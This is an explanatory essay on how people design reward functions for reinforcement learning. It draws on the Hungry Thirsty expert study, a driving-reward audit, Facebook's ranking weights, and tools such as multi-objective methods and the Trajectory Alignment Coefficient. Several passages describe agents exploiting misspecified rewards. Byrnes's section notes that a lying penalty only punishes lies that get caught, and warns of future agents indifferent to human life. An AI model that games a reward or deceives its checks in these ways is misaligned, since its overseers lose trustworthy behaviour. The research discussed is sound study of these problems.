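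Some rewards did work well across settings. The best one at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], and it did at least as well at 0.8 and 0.5 as the best rewards for those discount factors. Those were the two exceptions among the 18 comparisons. This reward is higher when the agent is fed and does not depend on thirst, so it is the task metric on a different scale. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1].

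Keeping the reward close to the metric therefore seems to give some protection, but the size of the reward values can still cause problems. The reward function [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] also rewards the creature only for being fed. With it, the creature was fed for about 300,000 of a million steps using Q-learning and about 60,000 using A2C.

### Comparing algorithms on a tuned reward

According to the driving audit, tuning a reward makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, and these experiments show how large the effect can be. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN kept the creature fed for about 139,000 steps and A2C for about 15,000, averaged over 30 runs. In a paper that used only this reward, DDQN would look about nine times as good as A2C. If the researchers had tuned the reward while using DDQN, part of that lead would come from their tuning.

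The same problem affects ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it was useful. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may drop without it only because the reward no longer suits the algorithm. Researchers can also inherit this bias, without tuning anything themselves, if they start from someone else's reward, and 15 of the 24 practitioners in the survey had started from one.

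Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward. One states the task and stays fixed. The other is a setting of the algorithm, like the learning rate, which the designer may tune to speed up learning. A fair comparison would allow equal tuning of each algorithm's training reward and judge all the algorithms by the fixed version. This takes more computing time, and someone has to write the fixed version, which is easy for Hungry Thirsty but hard for driving.

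### Thirty experts with an hour each

A computer search through thousands of rewards shows what can go wrong but not which rewards people choose, so Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design one for Hungry Thirsty. Each participant had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a class that covered it in depth.

Each participant was paid $40 and had an hour to work in a programming notebook while talking through their decisions. They chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, trained an agent, looked at the results and tried again as they liked. For every run, the notebook plotted the task metric and the return under the participant's reward, along with a map of where the agent spent its time. Participants had to train at least three agents, though they could train the same one three times. The researchers randomized whether the notebook asked for the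 reward or the algorithm first, to avoid nudging anyone towards tuning the reward. After 55 minutes each participant submitted a final combination, and the ten whose agents performed best earned another $10.

The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, so a good reward had to work in any of these layouts. The first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid. On the smaller grid, the food and water were 3 steps apart in the easiest layouts and 9 in the hardest, compared with 5 and 16 on the larger one.

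Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by calculating its best policy, without any learning from experience, using the participant's own discount factor. They called the reward valid in a layout if this policy kept the creature fed for as many steps as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were also valid when the two were in opposite corners. So 16 of the 30 participants (53 per cent) submitted a reward whose best policy wasn't the best policy for the task in at least some layouts.

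These experts had only four numbers to set and could see the true metric in the notebook throughout, but most of them still got the numbers wrong. Invalid rewards were more common on the larger grid (8 of 12) than on the smaller one (8 of 18).

### Why one participant's reward fails

Participant P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives the creature 1.0 when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when only one need is met, and −0.05 when neither is. Although these values look reasonable, a creature that stands at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it gets about 0.5 on every step without ever eating.

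Compare that with a trip to the food and back. The following arithmetic is approximate, and leaves out discounting and the 200-step limit. The walk to the food earns 0.5 a step, the same as staying at the water. Once the creature starts eating, its thirst returns after ten steps on average. On nine of those steps it earns 1.0, which is 0.5 more than it would have earned at the water. On the tenth it is fed but thirsty and earns 0.5. Eating therefore gains 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 in total. The creature then walks back hungry and thirsty, earning −0.05 a step where it could have had 0.5, so it loses 0.55 on each step of the return. The whole trip, compared with staying at the water, comes to:

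Food 3 steps away: 4.5 − (3 × 0.55) = +2.85

Food 9 steps away: 4.5 − (9 × 0.55) = −0.45

Only the short trip is worth making. The long trip is made worse by the chance that the creature becomes thirsty on the way out and has to turn back without eating. It reaches food 3 steps away without becoming thirsty 73 per cent of the time, but food 9 steps away only 39 per cent of the time. Allowing for this, trips earn an average of about 0.62 a step when the food is near and 0.39 when it is far, compared with 0.5 for standing at the water. Booth and colleagues computed the best policies and likewise found that P23's reward is valid for neighbouring corners but not for opposite ones.

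This is easy to miss by trial and error. Food and water are in opposite corners, which is the hard case, in 4 of the 12 possible layouts. If P23 trained an agent only once with a given reward, there was a two-in-three chance that the run didn't include the hard case. The agent would then have eaten regularly, and the plots would have looked fine.

### Scoring states one at a time

Most participants (83 per cent) chose their numbers by judging how good each state was. P25 gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, the worst. P25 also thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and so arrived at [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues report that the best policy for this reward is to drink forever. By staying at the water, the creature collects 0.3 a step and avoids the −1 for being hungry and thirsty.

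P25 and P23 treated the reward as a score for each state. A learning algorithm adds those scores up over time, so a mediocre state that the creature can occupy for 200 steps may earn more in total than an excellent one that it can reach only briefly and by giving up some reward. Ranking the states correctly is therefore not enough. If P23 had written [−0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 1.0], the ranking would have been the same, but eating would have gained 9 × 0.95 = 8.55 and the nine thirsty steps back would have lost only 0.9, so the long trip would have been worthwhile.

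Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water and not look for food. P23 nevertheless submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state. Knowing the principle is evidently not enough, because whether the agent stays at the water depends on the exact rewards and the distance to the food, which few people would work out in their heads.

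Booth and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that this inattention to accumulated reward was the main cause of invalid rewards. The arithmetic makes that convincing for P23 and P25. It's less certain for the whole group, because they don't report how many of the participants who scored states one at a time submitted an invalid reward. About 25 people had this habit and 14 participants submitted a valid reward, so the two groups overlap by at least nine. The notebook may also have encouraged the habit by asking for one number per state. An engineer who writes a driving reward as a sum of terms works in a different format, but rewarding each step of progress and penalizing a crash too little involves much the same oversight.

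Knox and Stone found in 2015 that people with no training in the field had the same habit. When asked to teach an agent by giving it rewards, they judged its current action and paid little attention to how the rewards would add up.

### Shaping without any need for it

All but one of the participants (97 per cent) shaped their rewards. The usual justification for shaping didn't apply, because every algorithm in the notebook could learn from the unshaped reward [0, 0, 1, 1].

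This doesn't prove that the participants were careless. Nobody had told them that the plain metric would work, and they had an hour to find something that did. The $10 bonus went to the agents with the highest cumulative performance, and shaping can speed up learning in this task, so participants had a good reason to try it. But they had no way to make sure that the hints were harmless. Potential-based shaping would have given them one, but they couldn't have expressed it as four numbers fixed in advance, because the reward it adds depends on the state the creature leaves as well as the state it enters.

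Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards, and only two of the 30 kept their first. Half of the participants identified a specific fault at least once before changing the reward. P5, for example, realised that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty also punished the agent on its way back to the water. Others guessed, such as P28, who reasoned about three of the states and then gave the fourth "some arbitrary small value".

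### Did the experts overfit their rewards?

Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) overfitted their reward functions. The 22 were those who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. The researchers trained DDQN, PPO and A2C, with standard settings, on every reward these participants had tried. They counted a participant as having overfitted if any discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps with any of the three algorithms. Training lasted a million steps, so the threshold amounts to an average of 4 extra fed steps in each run of 200 steps.

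P20 is the clearest case. Their early attempt, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], kept the creature fed for 138,092 steps with DDQN. P20 then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which kept it fed for only 1,031. The second reward divided by 100 is not so different from the first, so the algorithm may have failed because the numbers were too large.

The 68 per cent figure is the weakest of the main results. By the formal definition, a reward is overfitted only if it does better than its rival under the designer's own algorithm and settings. The test behind the figure discards the participant's algorithm and settings, so it doesn't check that half of the definition. It therefore also counts participants who picked a worse reward and would have done better with an earlier one under any settings.

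The test also gives each participant many chances to fail. Someone who tried four rewards has three discarded ones, and each is compared with the submitted reward under three algorithms, which makes nine comparisons. The participant fails if a discarded reward wins any of them. Each comparison uses averages over only ten runs, which can be unreliable. In the earlier experiments, Booth and colleagues first measured 232,055 fed steps for DDQN on [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], but the average was about 139,000 when they repeated the test with 30 new runs. They had picked that reward because its first result was extreme, so some drop was likely, but the drop was more than four times the 20,000 threshold.

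A stricter version of the measure, in the appendix, averages each reward's performance over all three algorithms before comparing the rewards. By this measure, 11 of 24 participants (46 per cent) overfitted. Participants are less likely to be counted as overfitting by chance, though the measure still doesn't account for the participant's own algorithm. By either measure, many participants already had a reward that worked better with other algorithms than the reward they submitted.

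### How far the results carry

The participants were experts mainly in that they had studied the subject. Seventeen were PhD students, five were master's students, seven were undergraduates and one was a postdoctoral researcher. None was recruited from industry. An engineer with years of experience might avoid P25's mistake, and would normally have more than an hour for the task.

The study's task was also easier than real reward design, where a reward may have a dozen terms and a training run may take days. In Hungry Thirsty, everyone knew exactly what counted as success because the instructions gave the task metric. Booth and colleagues point out that writing such a metric is often hard, and that their method couldn't be applied directly without one. Since the participants all had the same goal, the study covers only designer error and offers no evidence about what happens when a designer's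 values differ from other people's.

The percentages come from one toy problem, so we can't assume they hold in robotics or driving. The mechanism behind the invalid rewards is more general because it depends only on algorithms adding up rewards, which they do in every task.

### Later studies of designers at work

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment. In the closest study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between rewards for the small version of Hungry Thirsty. Each practitioner first saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 example runs, with video clips, and then had to pick the reward in each pair that better matched the expert's preferences. The rewards had been written by participants in Booth and colleagues' study, and some were rescaled.

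When participants had only the rewards and the ranking, they picked the reward function that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and six of the 11 participants did no better than that. Muslimani and colleagues judged the rewards by training three algorithms under a range of settings, so a reward is unlikely to have won just because it suited one algorithm. One participant complained that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

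In another condition, the participants also saw a score for how closely each reward's ranking of the 12 runs agreed with a simulated expert's, and they chose correctly 93 per cent of the time. The researchers had produced the expert's ranking from the task metric, so the score came from unusually reliable preferences.

This supports the finding that people are poor at predicting what a reward will lead to, but it isn't independent confirmation. Booth and Knox are among its authors, the task is the same, and the researchers deliberately selected rewards that differed in scale or scored states one at a time, the features that had caused trouble before. Three of the 11 participants also made every choice correctly without help. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) had 11 practitioners set the weights themselves in a more complex task, landing a simulated spacecraft.

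Designers' hunches about how to improve a reward have worked little better when researchers built them into software. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 of these hunches in programs that write and revise rewards automatically, and only four clearly helped.

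## The case for giving the trade-offs to the people affected

Even if better tools prevented every mistake like those the Hungry Thirsty experts made, so that a reward always led to exactly the behaviour its designer wanted, designers would still have to make trade-offs. Before training a self-driving car, for example, an engineer would have to put a number on how much extra risk to a cyclist is worth accepting to save a passenger a minute.

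People can reasonably disagree about that number, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make the engineer's opinion better than the cyclist's. Critics of hand-written rewards conclude that the people who will live with a system's behaviour, or someone accountable to them, should settle its trade-offs. The argument works even if every designer is careful and well-meaning, but it assumes that the trade-offs matter to other people and that those people would choose differently from the designers.

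### Where the designer's judgement enters

A designer who writes a reward function uses personal judgement to choose the attributes, weight them, and decide whether a trained policy is good enough.

Knox and colleagues include nearby residents among the people with a stake in a self-driving car, but residents' concerns affect the car only if the designer includes them in the reward. If the reward has no term for noise, a policy that keeps residents awake scores as well as a quiet one.

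Choosing how to measure an attribute also takes judgement. One obvious measure of progress is the fraction of the route the car completes. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that drops every passenger exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5 on this measure, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels. They add that the value of a drop-off point depends on the passenger's errand, which could be a trip to a pharmacy for urgent medicine or for a snack.

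The weights are even harder to choose, because the attributes come in different units. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and there's no obvious way to convert between these, let alone between them and a passenger's comfort. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, perhaps by estimating what people would pay for each outcome. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so lowering one person's risk of death by one in a million would be worth $11.60. With an official figure, the engineer doesn't have to choose that weight. But rich people can pay more than poor people to avoid the same risk, so somebody still has to decide whose willingness to pay should count.

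Deciding when the behaviour is good enough is the easiest of these judgements to overlook. The driving teams in the audit adjusted their rewards until the car's driving satisfied them. A pedestrian who encounters the finished car never sees the versions the team rejected, and one of those might have suited her better.

The right weights may differ between vehicles and regions, so Knox and colleagues think an ideal design might need many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input.

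### Do designers really differ?

There is little direct evidence that designers with different values write different rewards for the same task. The published driving rewards differed widely in the collision rates they allowed, but the tasks ranged from a racing game to driving through a crowd, so the differences may come from the tasks. The Hungry Thirsty participants wrote different rewards for one task, but they were given the goal and disagreed only about how to reach it.

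In a better test, several teams would each write a reward for the same car, without being given a metric, and then see how the other teams' cars drive. If a team preferred another team's car to its own, the difference probably came from a mistake, but if every team still preferred its own, it came from different values. Without such results, the argument rests on how plausible disagreements over values are, and on cases where records show who set the weights.

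### How Facebook's staff weighted a comment

One such case is the formula that Facebook adopted in early 2018 to rank posts in its News Feed. It was a ranking objective and not the reward of a reinforcement learning agent, but its designers also had to put numbers on things that people value. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021), describes from internal documents how staff arrived at a score for "meaningful social interactions":

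| Interaction with a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment of at least five tokens (roughly words) counted as significant and earned 30 points. The formula then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers. A short insult from a stranger could therefore earn 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value.

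*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports much the same scale but gives different values for RSVPs. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* dates the five-to-one weighting of emoji reactions over likes to 2017.

Facebook's staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 users in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments. Metz describes the weights as partly the result of trial and error and human judgement. Facebook's spokeswoman said the company had done a significant amount of research and run three tests on some users before the launch.

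Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that the change was meant to improve users' well-being. Hagey and Horwitz report that within months the company's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative because of the new formula. A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change could be the source of the world's divisions.

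This looks like designer error if the aim was well-being, but the company also wanted to stop a decline in comments and other engagement, and its staff disagreed about values when those aims conflicted. In April 2020 a team leader proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction score. Both knew about the false and divisive posts, but he gave more weight to the score than she did.

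Staff later reduced the angry emoji from 5 points to 1.5, and then to 0. According to a July 2020 planning document quoted by Metz, staff had consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 was more "externally defendable".

The Facebook case supports the argument that a few employees' judgements can affect billions of people. It also shows that surveying users may achieve little. Many of the users Facebook surveyed said they placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with no added text still counted five times as much as a like. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the survey seemed limited because the document didn't mention questions about the content of posts and comments. In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse, but they had no power to change the weights.

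### Five objections to tuning one weighted sum

The fullest criticism of letting engineers choose these trade-offs is in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022). One example is a dammed lake. Farmers downstream want the operator to store water in winter and spring and release it in the irrigation season. People on the shore want the water level kept within a certain range, because a fuller lake is more likely to flood. The power company wants electricity. An engineer would typically add a reward for power, a penalty for unmet irrigation demand and a large penalty for floods, then train the system, watch what it does and adjust the rewards and penalties. Hayes and colleagues make five objections to this approach.

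Some researchers call setting reward weights by hand a semi-blind process. The engineer tries a handful of weightings and stops at an acceptable one without knowing what the untried weightings would have produced, so a much better policy may have been available. One team, for example, used a single reward to train a controller to engage a wet clutch quickly and smoothly, and got acceptable results. A later team compared policies from several ways of combining the two aims, and some were better than any in the original work. Trying one reward after another also uses computing time that papers seldom report.

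The process also gives the decision to the wrong people. An engineer who sets the flood penalty has to guess what the government responsible for the lake would prefer, and then how the penalty will change the dam's operation. The second guess is difficult even for an expert, because doubling the reward for power doesn't double the power generated. Hayes and colleagues say that engineers should not carry this responsibility for important decisions.

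A single total makes behaviour hard to explain. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase and its owner wants to know why it didn't swerve. The total might show only that swerving would have lowered the expected return by 3.451. If the robot had learned a separate total for each objective, the owner could see that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner might think this estimate is wrong, or might accept it but think a small risk of annoying the dog was worth taking. These objections need different fixes, and the single total doesn't show which fix is needed.

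Some preferences don't fit into a weighted sum at all, as the example below shows.

Finally, people change their minds. A new government may care more about floods than the last one did, and an agent trained on the old weights then has to be trained further or replaced.

Most of these objections are to fixing the weights before anyone has seen the options. An engineer could address several of them by training on many weightings and showing the results to the people affected. Only the objection that some preferences don't fit a weighted sum applies to weighted sums themselves.

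### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose that a car can follow one of three policies, with these scores for safety and speed:

| Policy | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Fast | 0 | 10 |

Let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on speed. The weighted sums are then

Cautious: 10w

Compromise: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

Fast: 10(1 − w)

The cautious policy scores at least 5 when w is at least one half, and the fast policy scores more than 5 when w is smaller. The compromise scores 4 for every w, so it never gets the highest score, even if everyone concerned would choose it.

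A designer who tuned w by trial and error would find that raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 changed nothing, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 switched the car from the fastest possible driving to the most cautious, with no behavior in between. The designer might conclude that no compromise exists.

Judging each policy by its lower score does select the compromise, since the scores become 0, 4 and 0. But a learning algorithm adds up rewards step by step, and this rule can't be applied that way. Suppose a run earns (1, 0) on one step and (0, 1) on the next. The totals are (1, 1), so the lower total is 1, but adding up the lower score from each step gives 0. Hayes and colleagues say that within many reinforcement learning frameworks such preferences can't be turned into a reward in advance. A designer can sometimes solve this by having the agent track both totals and giving it the lower one as its reward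 at the end of the run, but that makes the reward sparse and harder to learn from.

The objection has limits. If the compromise scored (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it, so weighted sums miss only compromises that are poor enough on average. A car that chose between the extreme policies by tossing a coin would average (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. A fleet owner who cares only about averages should therefore prefer the coin, but a passenger who could end up in the car with a safety score of 0 may not. Hayes and colleagues similarly note that a commuter might want to balance cost and comfort over many journeys or within each one, and that these aims need different methods.

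### Computing the options and leaving the choice open

Hayes and colleagues propose multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and the algorithm produces a set of policies instead of one. It can discard any policy if another does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The people responsible then choose from the rest. For the lake, they could compare figures for flood risk, lost crops and electricity, which mean more to a farmer than a penalty of 50 or 500. If they later change their minds, the operator can switch to another policy from the set.

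The designer still has to choose an algorithm that can find the (4, 4) policy. Trying different weights will never find it, but an algorithm that keeps every undominated policy will, because neither extreme beats it on both scores.

Long lists of objectives are another difficulty. Hayes and colleagues cite work that considers some seventeen objectives in buying a single tank. Even with two levels of each, there would be 131,072 combinations, too many for anyone to choose from sensibly. Somebody would have to shorten the list first, and could easily remove the option that another person wanted.

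Hayes and colleagues list applications of multi-objective methods in fields from drug design to traffic management, so the methods work outside toy problems, but this doesn't show that affected people can use them. The lake is an example of where the approach would help; farmers and shore residents did not actually choose a policy. Wind farms have to balance power against wear on the turbines. Hayes and colleagues say that current practice often uses a weighted sum based on the operators' expertise, and that operators should preferably receive a range of strategies to examine. Operators know their turbines well, but a wind farm affects other people too.

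### Putting the choices on record

A more modest proposal leaves the designer in charge but makes the choices public. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue that specifying a reward often amounts to making public policy. They want designers to document such decisions so that outside auditors can check them and people can challenge them in court.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper, sets out what a report should contain. The report's six sections cover basic details of the system, what it optimises and why, its effects on institutions and people, its engineering, its evaluation, and plans for maintaining it. Designers have to explain how they scaled the terms of the reward against each other, which metrics they used for tuning but left out of the reward, whose interests they treated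 as out of scope, and how users can contest a decision. They also keep a log of changes and can name events that would force a review, such as a demand from a stakeholder group with the power to call for an audit.

Gilbert and colleagues tried the format on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, with help from its designers. They also wrote reports for MuZero, a game-playing program, the film recommender MovieLens, and the traffic-control project Flow. This shows that people can fill in the form for real systems, but working with a system's designers doesn't test whether a report gives affected people any influence. Outsiders would have learned from a report on Facebook's formula in 2018 that a comment was worth thirty likes, but Facebook could still have left the number unchanged.

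### Combining many people's preferences

Other researchers want to build the disagreement into the method. They borrow from social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision.

*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) is about programmes with too few resources to help everyone, such as a health service. A health worker types an instruction, for example to prioritise low-income people and older people, and a language model writes candidate reward functions. This instruction is ambiguous. One reward might count only people who are both poor and old, while another might give a point for each, so that someone who is both counts twice as much as someone who is only old.

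Verma and colleagues found that when an earlier system let the language model choose the reward function, it sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes chose a reward that harmed one group when better ones were available. There were also side effects, such as highly educated people doing worse when the instruction was to prioritise people with low incomes and didn't mention education.

Their own system scores every candidate on each part of the instruction and then applies a rule that the user has selected. The three rules they test would treat the cautious, compromise and fast policies like this:

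| Policy | Sum of scores | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise (4, 4) | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Fast (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the scores favours the extremes, while multiplying them or taking the lowest favours the compromise. Choosing the rule is therefore a judgement about fairness, though a more visible one than a weight in the code. The "voters" in this system are the parts of one user's instruction. Because the patients don't vote, the experiments test a way of balancing goals rather than a way of consulting people.

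Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, give each stakeholder a reward function that scores every combination of action and outcome between 0 and 1. A program predicts the outcome of each action, calculates each stakeholder's expected reward, and applies a compromise rule. In two case studies, its decisions did better on several measures than decisions based on prediction alone. But Vineis and colleagues allow the scores to come from stakeholders or from synthetic data, so good results don't by themselves show that the method works when real people supply the scores. They also assume that people report their preferences honestly, which is doubtful when exaggerating could get them a better outcome.

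In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) go further and argue for collective decisions at every stage of development, including whether to build a system at all and what data, model and reward function to use. They suggest deliberation, or representation by civil society groups and regulators, because most people aren't experts. Their framework is theoretical, and they note that they present no empirical studies of stakeholder involvement.

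### What consultation leaves undecided

All these proposals need someone to decide which objectives to list and whom to ask. Knox and colleagues point out that somebody often still has to choose how to combine the attributes after multi-objective training, before the car can drive. Bachmann and colleagues accept that stakeholder groups may deserve different weights and that people should decide those weights democratically too. They suggest this could be done through a council with expert advisers, though somebody would have to appoint it.

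This is a fair objection to any claim that consultation removes subjectivity, but it doesn't show that an engineer's choice is as good as anyone's. A water authority that answers to an elected government also has to make judgements about flood risk, but residents can complain to it and vote out the politicians in charge. Designers face the same question of whose judgements count when they learn a reward from people's choices.

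Combining preferences also has technical limits. Suppose a new traffic system would save one person a minute and put another at risk of injury. If the program scales each person's scores from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, the minute counts as much as the risk of injury. If it leaves the scores unscaled, whoever uses the biggest numbers has the most influence. Having a language model balance the preferences only hides the problem. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies models that judge plans for groups with conflicting wishes, finds that a model can apply different implicit weights when it evaluates the same plan again, and so give it a different score.

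Consultation can also be just for show. Vineis and colleagues summarise earlier criticism of "participation washing" and of projects that collect people's preferences once without giving them any part in how the system makes or reviews its decisions. Facebook's survey fits that description fairly well.

Finally, many tasks, such as stacking a red block on a blue one, leave little to argue about. Hayes and colleagues accept that a single sum may be good enough where losing the best trade-off would do little harm, and that ordinary methods are enough for a person who can state their preferences as a weighted sum. Even in driving, the worst faults in the audit weren't matters of opinion. Seven of nine rewards scored a crash above staying parked, which the designers could have found by arithmetic, without consulting cyclists. After correcting that fault, they would still have had to choose how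 many kilometres per collision to accept, and cyclists might well have disagreed with their choice.

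## The case for keeping a written reward and correcting its errors

Knox and colleagues found the worst faults in the driving rewards by arithmetic, without a car, a simulator or a training run. Supporters of hand-written rewards can cite the audit as evidence for their side, because anyone with the code could have found these serious faults in an afternoon.

A hand-written reward is usually short enough to read in a few minutes. Because its numbers are written down, a team can argue about whether the penalty for a collision should be 10 points or 10,000. Version-control software records who changed a number and when, so if a car starts braking late after an update, an engineer can find the change and undo it. She can also test the reward before training by running it on recordings of old drives and checking that a parked car scores above a crashed one. On this view, designers should keep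 writing rewards by hand and respond to the audit by adding more checks like its eight.

People who can read a reward may still not foresee the behavior it leads to, which is the weak point of the case for keeping written rewards. Muslimani and colleagues found this when they asked practitioners to choose between rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. Scoring example runs is the easiest way to test a reward, but hardly any of the designers in Booth and colleagues' survey had done it. To correct errors, researchers have proposed tools that help designers write better rewards and systems that treat the reward they receive as possibly wrong.

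### Byrnes's argument for a new field

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems, argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that reward functions get far too little study for the influence they have. A program like AlphaZero, which learns board games, learns to win if it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two numbers are swapped, it learns to lose, which in Reversi takes a different strategy. Yet Byrnes thinks a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers study how the brain learns from rewards such as food but pay much less attention to the parts of the brain that determine what is rewarding.

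Byrnes is mainly worried about systems much more capable than today's robots. He thinks reinforcement learning may one day produce agents with human-like general intelligence, and that the wrong reward would make such an agent indifferent to whether people live or die. He says nobody knows what the right reward would be. He wants a field that looks for it in both AI research and biology, since the human brain's reward function at least sometimes leads to compassion and respect for norms.

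Some of this is speculative. To show how far AI has to go, Byrnes says that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while companies have spent 15 years and billions of dollars on self-driving cars. A reader replied that reward functions probably explain little of this gap, because evolution and years of everyday experience prepare people for driving, and engineers designed the roads for human drivers. But the argument from neglect doesn't depend on that comparison. The driving audit and the Hungry Thirsty experiments support it well enough, because experts made basic mistakes that a standard course on reward design could have taught them to avoid.

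Byrnes isn't defending the rewards that people write now, and one of his examples is a problem for anyone who is. A penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because the code can only penalize the lies it detects. Designers can miss this because the first sounds like a good idea and the second sounds like a bad one. A reviewer who reads "lying: −10" learns what the designer intended, but has to inspect the lie detector to learn what the agent will be penalized for.

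### A score for agreement with a person

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, turns the test on recorded runs into a number. Muslimani and colleagues designed it for the common situation in which one person knows the task and another writes the reward. The first person looks at pairs of runs and says which is better in each. A program then calculates the return of each run under the proposed reward and counts how often the run with the higher return is also the one the person preferred. If neither side calls any pair a tie, the score is

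TAC = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

If the reward matches the preference in 8 of 10 comparisons and reverses it in the other 2, the score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Scores range from 1, when the reward matches every preference, to −1, when it reverses them all.

Ties need a longer formula. Let P be the number of agreements, Q the disagreements, X the pairs that only the reward ties and Y the pairs that only the person ties. Then

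TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

If the reward agrees with the person on 8 pairs and gives equal returns to the other 2, the score is 8/√(10 × 8), or about 0.89.

The person can also compare gambles, which matters for driving. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, arriving safely earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. A car that arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so this reward ranks it above the parked car. Most people would rather the car stayed parked. The three outcomes and the gamble make six pairs. The reward's ranking matches the person's on five pairs and differs on one, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

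That score looks respectable, but the one disagreement would put a reckless car on the road. TAC gives it no more weight than a disagreement about which of two safe drives was smoother. A designer should therefore look at the individual disagreements as well as the score. In the study of reward selection, eight of the 11 practitioners preferred the version of the tool that charted where the two rankings differed.

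Unlike the usual trial-and-error loop, TAC requires no training, so a designer can check a change to the weights at once and can't overfit the reward to a particular learning algorithm while doing so. It also doesn't need a true reward for comparison. Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged if the runs start from the same conditions, because such shaping adds the same constant to every expected return. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also leaves the score unchanged.

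Because of this last property, TAC can't detect when a reward's numbers are too large for the algorithm, which seems to be why some of the Hungry Thirsty rewards failed. The score also depends on which runs the person sees. Muslimani and colleagues recommend runs that differ widely in behaviour, and in Hungry Thirsty they found that scores from 12 runs closely tracked scores from 1,200. A real driving task would surely need more than 12. Comparing runs also can't reveal a loophole that none of the recorded cars uses.

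### Eight weights for a lunar lander

Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tested whether the score also helps people set weights from scratch. All 11 participants used reinforcement learning in their work and had a master's degree or a doctorate. They set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The weights covered progress towards the landing pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, use of each of the two engine types, crashing and landing safely.

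Each participant watched 15 pairs of video clips and saw which clip in each pair an expert preferred. They then adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. After every change, they saw the return the new weights gave each clip, and six of them also saw the TAC score. Nobody trained an agent during the session. Afterwards, the researchers trained agents on each final reward and measured how often the agents landed with at least one leg on the pad, over 125 landings per reward.

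| Group | Success rate for each participant's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.99 | 0.20 |
| With the score | 0, 0.17, 0.60, 0.99, 1, 1 | 0.63 |

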